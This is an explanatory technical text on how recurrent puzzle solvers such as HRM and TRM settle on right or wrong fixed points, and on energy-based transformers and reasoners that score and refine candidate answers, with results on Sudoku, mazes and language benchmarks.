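HRM can solve Sudokus that most people can't, yet it can fail on one with a single empty cell. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested it on finished grids with one row or one cell hidden. HRM reached and kept the correct answer on only about 75 percent of them. In some failures it found the solution in the first two steps and then changed it to a wrong answer, and in others it never found the solution.

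They attribute this to the training puzzles, which were all extremely hard. The model had little practice at starting from an almost finished grid and leaving it alone. Adding easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the hidden digits filled in, eliminated the failures on simple puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

Hard puzzles had a different problem. Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from step to step, which looks like gradual refinement. On a single puzzle, the error usually drops a little, stays flat for many steps and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. Ren and Liu describe four patterns:

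| Pattern | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Trivial success | reaches the solution in the first few steps |
| Non-trivial success | stays near a wrong answer for many steps, then jumps to the solution |
| Trivial failure | wanders or oscillates without settling |
| Non-trivial failure | settles at a fixed point that gives a wrong answer |

The second and fourth patterns occur because one puzzle can have several fixed points. In one example, Ren and Liu mapped the states around a correct fixed point and an incorrect one. The model reached the solution in one or two steps from any state near the correct point, but when it started nearer the incorrect point, it stayed there for many steps or permanently. HRM always starts from the same state, so the puzzle and the weights determine which fixed point it reaches first, and it tends to stay there.

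A wrong grid can be hard to leave because every small correction seems to make it worse. Ren and Liu measure this by counting the surplus repeats in every row, column and box:

E = Σ max(0, number of times a digit occurs − 1)

A legal grid has E = 0. Suppose someone swaps a 5 and a 7 that share a row and a box in a solved grid. The row and the box still contain every digit once, but each of the two columns now has a repeat, so E = 2. Correcting only the first cell leaves two 5s in the row, the box and one column, so E rises to 3. Correcting both cells brings it to 0. In the mapped example, E also rose slightly between the wrong fixed point and the right one. Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM actually minimises E.

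### Giving the model more attempts

If HRM keeps the first fixed point it finds, different starting conditions may lead it to a better one. Ren and Liu could not get consistent results by disturbing the state directly, so they varied the puzzle and the weights:

- They relabelled the digits, for example by turning every 1 into a 4 and every 4 into a 1. The puzzle is logically the same, but HRM has a separate vector for each digit and treats it as new. Nine relabelled versions raised accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 percent.
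- They used ten copies of the weights from different points in the second half of training, which raised accuracy to 64.2 percent. An earlier copy sometimes solved puzzles that the final one could not.

The two together reached 85.4 percent, and adding the easier training puzzles raised the total to 96.9 percent. The final answer is the most frequent one among the runs that the halting head stopped. Runs that never stopped count as failures, so the head helps determine the answer here, although Ren and Liu did not measure how much.

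On Maze-Hard, the same approach raised accuracy from 74.5 to 93.3 percent. Almost all of the gain came from using different copies of the weights. False fixed points were rarer there, and most failures came from instability.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. The experiments support only the narrower finding that a second attempt from a different start often succeeds when running the first one longer would not. That alone doesn't rule out reasoning, since people also solve puzzles on a second try after a wrong assumption.

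The noise that Sghaier and colleagues added to TRM works in a similar way. On one puzzle that the model normally failed, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed near the usual wrong answer and 8 reached the right one. Random starting states can also help if the model trains with them, as they did for Anil and colleagues. *Resample the Answer* (2026) cites an experiment in which random starting states raised single-run accuracy from 84.1 percent to at best 87.3 percent.

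### Failure, completion and stability

A wrong grid after 16 steps may also mean that the model needs more time. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two TRMs for 512 outer steps on 1,000 Sudokus from a list of especially hard ones. The percentage solved rose sharply:

| Model | 16 steps | 512 steps | Unsolved at 16 but solved later |
|---|---|---|---|
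| TRM with attention | 59.2 | 87.5 | 283 of 408 |
| TRM without attention | 74.4 | 91.9 | 175 of 256 |

More than two thirds of the apparent failures were therefore unfinished computations. The weights did not change and training had used at most 16 steps, so this is depth extrapolation on puzzles of the usual size. A third model, which had attention but came from a different training run, improved less, from 52.1 to 72.6 percent.

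Krishna and colleagues separate three things that a single accuracy figure mixes together. Completion is the first step at which the whole grid is correct. Settling means that the state has almost stopped moving, which they measure by the size of each update relative to the state:

δ = ‖sₜ − sₜ₋₁‖ / ‖sₜ₋₁‖

Stability describes what happens to a small disturbance of the state, which may shrink or grow at the next step.

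In the model with attention, δ for the scratch state at step 16 was typically 0.025 on puzzles already solved and 0.763 on those solved later. On almost all the puzzles solved later, the answer state made its largest move so far at the step that completed the grid, rather than approaching the solution gradually. Movement then fell sharply. Only 16 of the 875 solved puzzles lost their solution, and all 16 had recovered it by step 512. The other model never lost a solution.

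On the 125 puzzles that the first model never solved, its state kept changing until the end. These puzzles were no harder by the usual rating, which counts the guesses a solver program has to undo. The median was 20, compared with 27 for the puzzles that the model solved within 16 steps.

Solved states are stable only in a limited sense, because some small pushes can grow before they shrink. A small push along the direction in which the state is already moving typically shrinks at the next step, to about 0.3 of its size or less in the model with attention and to about half in the other model. A push in the most sensitive direction can grow about 27-fold in the model with attention and between six- and sevenfold in the other. The model with attention typically absorbs such a push within 16 steps, while in the other model it is typically still almost twice its original size by then. A network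 can therefore keep its answers reliably without meeting the strict condition of Bear and colleagues, whose contractions would rule out any such growth.

Longer runs help more on some puzzles than on others. On the pencil puzzles, Sghaier and colleagues ran TRM for 1,600 steps instead of 16, and accuracy rose only from 81.2 to 83.4 percent. When they used the same amount of computation for 100 noisy runs and let the head choose among them, accuracy was about 94 percent.

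### Convergence as a sign of correctness

When the TRMs work on hard Sudokus, a settled state is strong evidence that the answer is right. A state that is still changing is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, because many of these puzzles only need more steps. Settling is a less reliable sign in HRM, which sometimes settles on a wrong grid on these puzzles.

A threshold chosen for one task can fail on another. Krishna and colleagues also ran a TRM on 1,000 mazes for 16 steps:

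| Answer | Mazes | Typical δ of the scratch state |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference path | 788 | 0.0000014 |
| Valid path, but a different one | 191 | 0.0000041 |
| Invalid path | 21 | 0.0019 |

A threshold of 0.1 would separate the typical solved Sudoku from the typical unsolved one, but here it would accept even the typical invalid path. A much lower threshold could reject many of the 21 invalid paths. It would not reject the 116 valid paths that were longer than the reference, because as a group they had settled almost as completely as the right answers. Krishna and colleagues also had to repeat the calculation at higher numerical precision to measure such small movements.

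Settling predicts correctness less well when training has left some wrong answers stable too. The halting head can add information because it is trained to predict whether the answer is correct. In the failed runs that Sghaier and colleagues examined, the head's score stayed low at every step while the state was stuck.

For Sudoku, a short program that checks the rules does better than either signal. It would have caught all 469 wrong grids from the third Sudoku model in an earlier 16-step test, since each one broke a rule. ARC-AGI has no such check, because the solver has to find the rule. On ARC-AGI-2, the noisy runs and the halting head, combined with the usual vote over altered copies of each task, raised the score only from 7.4 to 8.5 percent. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the head has more trouble recognising right answers when they are hard to verify.

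## Energy-based transformers as built-in verifiers

The halting heads of the small puzzle solvers learn from answers already marked right or wrong. Gladstone and colleagues' energy-based transformer (EBT) instead learns to score answers by training on ordinary data, such as plain text. The same network then uses those scores to find answers.

An ordinary transformer takes a context and outputs a prediction. An EBT takes a context x and a candidate prediction y, and outputs a single number, the energy E(x, y), which is low when the two fit together. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the usual link to probability:

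p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible candidate, which is usually impossible to compute. However, Z is the same for any two candidates for the same context, so their energies are enough to compare their probabilities. Under this interpretation, a candidate with energy 2 is about 2.7 times as probable as one with energy 3.

### How an EBT predicts a token

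For text, the candidate is a whole probability distribution over the vocabulary, not a single word. To predict the next token, the model follows these steps:

1. Fill a list of 50,277 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with random noise.
2. Turn the list into probabilities, average the vectors of all the tokens with these probabilities as weights, and place the result after the context.
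3. Run the transformer, which outputs the energy.
4. Work out how the energy would change if each number in the list changed slightly. These slopes form the gradient.
5. Move every number a little in the direction that lowers the energy, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with α as the step size, each round computes

yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ − α∇E(x, yᵢ)

The weights stay fixed and only the candidate changes. After the last round, the candidate list gives the predicted probabilities. An EBT therefore iterates on a fixed input and takes in the context again at every step, as with input injection.

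### Three steps downhill

Suppose the candidate is a single number and its energy is the smaller of (y − 3)² and (y + 2)² + 1. This energy has two valleys, one with its lowest point at 3 and a shallower one at −2. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the distance to the bottom of the valley. At y = 7 the slope is 2 × (7 − 3) = 8, so the first step moves the candidate by 0.25 × 8 = 2, to 5. The table follows two runs with different starting points:

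| Step | Run A: candidate | Energy | Run B: candidate | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 16 | −4 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | −2.25 | 1.06 |

More steps would bring run A closer to 3, where the energy is 0. They would never get run B out of its valley, just as more iterations often fail to make HRM correct a wrong grid. But run A ended at a lower energy, so the model can discard run B. An EBT can therefore use extra computation to take more steps on one candidate, or to try several candidates from different random starts and keep the one with the lowest energy. The second option is best-of-N with the model as its own verifier, and it applies to every token.

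### Training through the steps

Older training methods lower the energy of right answers and raise the energy of wrong ones. This becomes impractical for large outputs, because the number of possible wrong answers grows exponentially with output size. Gladstone and colleagues instead run the descent from random noise, compare the final candidate with the right answer, and backpropagate through all the steps to adjust the weights. For text, the error is calculated as in an ordinary language model, from the probability of the token that came next.

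A model with one weight, m, shows how this works. Let the energy be (y − m)², the step size 0.25 and the starting point 7. Three steps then give

y₃ = 0.125 × 7 + 0.875m

With m = 3 the result is 3.5. If the right answer is 4, a larger m would bring the result closer, so training raises m. This adjustment requires calculating how the slope of the energy changes with m, which is a second derivative (a derivative of a derivative) and takes a lot of computation. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that training an EBT with two steps takes 6.66 times as much arithmetic as training an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same text.

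The example also shows how training can go wrong. If every run starts at 7 and takes exactly three steps, training ends with m = 3.57, because that makes the third step land on 4. The lowest energy is then at 3.57 instead of 4, so a fourth step moves the answer from 4 to 3.79. This is overthinking, and it has the same cause as in the networks that Bansal and colleagues studied.

Gladstone and colleagues reduce the problem in several ways. They vary the number of steps and the step size during training. They keep a replay buffer, which stores candidates from earlier runs so that new runs can continue from them, and the model in effect trains on longer runs. They also add random noise at each step, which moves the candidate through more of the surrounding energy landscape. However, training with many steps was unstable, so most of their models took only two or three.

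### What the energy measures

The training error depends on the slopes of the energy but not directly on its height. If the network added 10 to the energy of every candidate for one context, each descent would take the same steps. Training therefore does not fix how energies for different contexts compare. In practice, the trained models assigned lower energies to easily predicted words, such as "the" and "but", than to "fox" or "problem", so the height carried some information about uncertainty.

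The energies are easier to compare within a single context, but training shapes them only in the regions that the candidates pass through. A candidate from outside those regions may get a low energy by accident.

A low energy means that a candidate distribution over tokens fits the text so far, not that a statement is true, so common mistakes can also have low energy. Training uses the ordinary prediction error, which requires no labels for correctness. This makes the method widely applicable but limits what the score means.

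### The gains in perplexity

Most of the language results are perplexities. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that a model gives to the n tokens that actually occur:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If three tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among four tokens each time.

Gladstone and colleagues tested their training measures on Dyck Languages, a benchmark about closing nested brackets, which looks very different from the web text in training. The table shows by what percentage perplexity improved with extra computation at inference:

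| Training | More steps | More steps and lowest energy |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Without noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Without replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |

When the number of steps was fixed in training, running longer did not help, much as in the one-weight example. With all the measures in place, choosing among candidates by energy raised the improvement from 7.19 to 18.7 percent. But a model trained without noise improved by 17.2 percent from more steps, without any additional candidates. Much of the apparent benefit of selection therefore comes from offsetting the harm that noise does to a single run.

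These percentages also represent small absolute gains. Gladstone and colleagues report elsewhere that their model has a perplexity of about 125 on this benchmark. From there, an 18.7 percent improvement would raise the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 0.8 to 1.0 percent.

"Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers" reports that extra computation improves an energy-based transformer's (EBT's) language performance by 29 percent more than it improves an ordinary transformer's. This is the largest improvement in perplexity on four sets of text unlike the training data. The ordinary transformer cannot use more computation per token, so its improvement is zero by construction. The comparison shows that an EBT can gain from more computation per token, but not that it gains more than another model that can also iterate.

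Choosing the best of five candidates helped more as training went on, improving perplexity by 4 to 8 percent early on and by 10 to 14 percent later. Extrapolating this trend, Gladstone and colleagues expect much larger gains with a thousand times as much training data. However, they saw the trend on only one of their benchmarks, the bracket benchmark.

On ordinary text, choosing among ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than choosing between two, especially early in training. This was probably because the energy function scored some bad candidates too favorably, as TRM's halting head did under strong noise.

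### Small models and a missing comparison

The language models in these tests were too small to benefit from a chain of thought. According to the description of the experiment, they had about 6 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, though a table of settings lists a size with 49 million. The EBT had a lower perplexity than the ordinary transformer on school mathematics problems (43.3 compared with 49.6). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the text, not how many problems it solves. On the training text, the EBT did slightly worse (33.4 compared with 31.4).

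In other experiments, with models of up to 800 million parameters, EBTs improved faster than ordinary transformers as data and model size grew. Many of these experiments used a more stable variant that lacks the measures in the table. Gladstone and colleagues checked that the variant designed for extra computation improved with scale at least as fast, but it started from a worse level. The evidence that EBTs learn efficiently therefore comes largely from different models than the evidence that they gain from extra steps.

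The results on images are more convincing. The EBT removed noise from images better than a diffusion transformer, a model that cleans up an image over many small steps. On images with twice as much noise as those used in training, the EBT had an average squared error per pixel of 305, compared with 719 for the diffusion transformer, and needed 3 passes through the network instead of 300.

In these experiments, Gladstone and colleagues compared EBTs with ordinary transformers and diffusion transformers, but not with recurrent-depth models. They argued that recurrent-depth models are at a disadvantage without verification, but did not test this claim.

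### Learning the steps without the height

An EBT computes an energy and uses its gradient to find the next step. A model with recurrent depth outputs the next state directly, so Gladstone and colleagues regard it as having learned the descent steps without the energy. In the example with two valleys, such a model could make the same moves and end at 3.5 and −2.25, but it would not compute the energies, 0.25 and 1.06, that show which result is better. They conclude that it needs an additional verifier, which an EBT has built in.

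Energy descent describes some recurrent-depth models better than others, because not every update rule follows the slope of an energy. For example, the update (a, b) → (−b, a) takes the state (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). Descent with small steps can never return to its starting point, because the energy falls at every step. Huginn's state for the token "3" also moved in an orbit, which is hard to describe as descent on one energy. Recurrent-depth models therefore allow a wider range of updates than energy models, although Gladstone and colleagues call energy models a generalisation of recurrent-depth models.

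A more practical objection is that a separate classifier can supply the missing score, as the one trained on Huginn's states does. In HRM and TRM, a single linear layer is enough. Gladstone and colleagues themselves say that a reward model, which is trained to score answers, becomes an energy model if you reverse the sign of its score. Dai and Du likewise treat choosing among sampled answers as one way of minimising an energy.

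Other methods can therefore provide a verifier too, but an EBT is distinctive because it learns its score without marked answers and uses the same score to guide its search. Learning without marked answers is an advantage in areas where answers are hard to mark, provided the score is good enough. Guiding the search with the score could also improve the search, but only a comparison with recurrent-depth models can show whether it does.

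### Energy models on Sudoku

Before the EBT, one of its contributors, Yilun Du, had published two methods with other colleagues that applied energy descent to reasoning problems, IREM in 2022 and IRED in 2024. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes IREM as descending a learned energy directly over candidate solutions. IRED replaces the single energy with a sequence of landscapes, from smooth to detailed, so that descent can reach the right region before refining the details. It also borrows from diffusion models by training on solutions with added noise, which teaches the model the direction back to the solution at each stage and makes training more stable. Both methods dealt only with small problems, whereas the EBT applied energy descent to language and video.

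In November 2026, Chen and colleagues, including Gladstone and Du, compared energy descent with recurrent depth. Their model, the energy-based reasoner (EBR), uses nearly the same transformer block as TRM. TRM's block outputs the next state, while EBR's outputs an energy, and gradient descent on that energy updates the state. A separate output layer turns the state into a grid. Each iteration has 21 descent steps.

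EBR solved far more of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles than TRM:

| Model | 8 iterations | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 79.3 | 83.6 | 86.6 | not reported |
| EBR, one run | 92.0 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| EBR, lowest energy of five runs | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

EBR has 1.8 million parameters, fewer than TRM, and uses about half as much computation per iteration. It trained with at most four iterations, so its improvement up to 64 iterations is depth extrapolation. TRM also continues to improve, but reached only 92.1 percent after 320 iterations. Stopping when the slope is nearly zero cut EBR's average from 64 iterations to 5.6 without lowering accuracy.

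Choosing the run with the lowest energy worked better than choosing the run that had converged most fully, and it nearly always picked a correct answer when at least one run had produced one. Here the energy value does contain information that convergence lacks.

### The role of marked answers

The ablations show what EBR depends on. Each figure is the percentage of Sudokus solved in a single run, from one training run per version:

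| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Basic EBR | 98.96 |
| Fixed step size in training | 97.59 |
| Halting head in place of the convergence loss | 92.42 |
| Learned update in place of energy descent | 60.05 |
| No convergence loss | 45.32 |

Replacing energy descent with a learned update lowered accuracy by almost 39 points, to 60 percent, which is strong evidence that descent helps within this design. But Chen and colleagues kept every other setting they had chosen for EBR. TRM also uses a learned update and solves 87.4 percent with its own settings, so the 60 percent result greatly understates what learned updates can do.

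The convergence loss mattered even more. It turns the size of the last movements into a score between 0 and 1, and trains that score towards 1 if the whole grid is right and 0 otherwise, so right answers should settle and wrong ones should keep moving. This training requires labelled answers, as does TRM's halting head. EBR's success is good evidence that energy can guide search and selection, but not that verification can emerge from unlabelled data, which was the original hope.

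On mazes, EBR's advantage was small. EBR matched the reference path in 87.4 percent of cases with one run and 88.3 percent when it chose among five runs. When any shortest path counted as correct, selection raised accuracy from 94.1 to 94.8 percent.

An early version of the maze energy could also wrongly be lower for a long detour than for the shortest path. The total energy is a sum over squares, and the network had learned to give squares on the path negative values, so extra squares could lower the total. Chen and colleagues fixed this by not allowing negative values, which worked because they knew what a good path looks like.

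### Several right answers

EBTs had trouble with inputs that have many good answers. If 3 and −3 are both correct, a model that learns a single wide energy valley covering both will have its lowest energy near 0, which is wrong. Similarly, Gladstone and colleagues got blurry images when they trained EBTs to generate images from captions, because hundreds of different images can fit one caption. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) has since reported stable training of large energy-based models for image generation.

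Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by running two candidates at once during training. They corrected only the better one, comparing it with the nearest known solution. On the queens puzzle with partly filled 8 × 8 boards, this raised accuracy from 65 to 100 percent. Twenty runs per board together found 98 percent of the different solutions, counting at most 20 per board.

### Energy in language models since 2025

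In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test for language of energy descent against a learned update. They redesigned a transformer block so that its output is the gradient of an energy, and repeated the block 12 times. A learned matrix scales each step, so the energy need not fall every time, but they prove that it eventually does under certain conditions. An earlier design, the Energy Transformer of 2023, lowers its energy at every update. It completed images well, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), but was not suited to predicting text from left to right.

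On web text, NRGPT had an average validation loss of 3.467 (a perplexity of about 32.0), while an ordinary repeated block reached 3.454 (31.6). The difference is well within the variation between training runs, so the energy had no noticeable effect here. A standard transformer with 12 separate layers and more parameters did much better than either, with a perplexity of 18.6. Dehmamy and colleagues suggest using the energy to decide when to stop, but leave that to future work.

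The large advantage on Sudoku therefore did not appear in this language model. One possible reason is that EBR learns from correctness labels and takes hundreds of steps, while NRGPT learns only to predict the next token and takes 12.

In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built larger energy-based language models, with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Their model starts with a random state at each position, adjusts it to lower its energy, and then predicts the next token from the text and the improved state. The largest version scored an average of 44.7 percent on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8 percent for an ordinary transformer trained on the same number of tokens. The advantage was also between four and five percentage points with two other training datasets.

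These models took only one descent step, and Pu and colleagues did not test more steps or choose among candidates by energy. With a single step, the training error depends only on the slope at the random starting point, so training does not require lower energy to mean a better prediction. The comparison also controls for training text but not for computation. The energy model runs forwards and backwards to take its step, then runs again to predict, and this extra computation may explain part of its advantage. The usual software for splitting a model across processors does not handle second derivatives efficiently, so each model has to fit on one processor, which makes larger versions difficult to train.

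The closest thing to a replication comes from Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory*. They trained their own EBT with 191 million parameters and tested it on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gets about 25 percent right:

| Descent steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 100 questions | 52.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
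| OpenBookQA, 500 questions | 26.4 | 26.6 | 25.6 | 27.2 | 26.6 |

Ten steps took almost nine times as long as one but made practically no difference. Choosing the best number of steps for each question would have reached 60.0 and 36.4 percent. Malloy and colleagues trained a separate controller to make that choice, and it reached 58.0 and 29.4 percent, but they picked its settings from 450 combinations using the same test questions. They also chose answers by token probabilities, not by energy, so the experiment tests longer descent but not verification.
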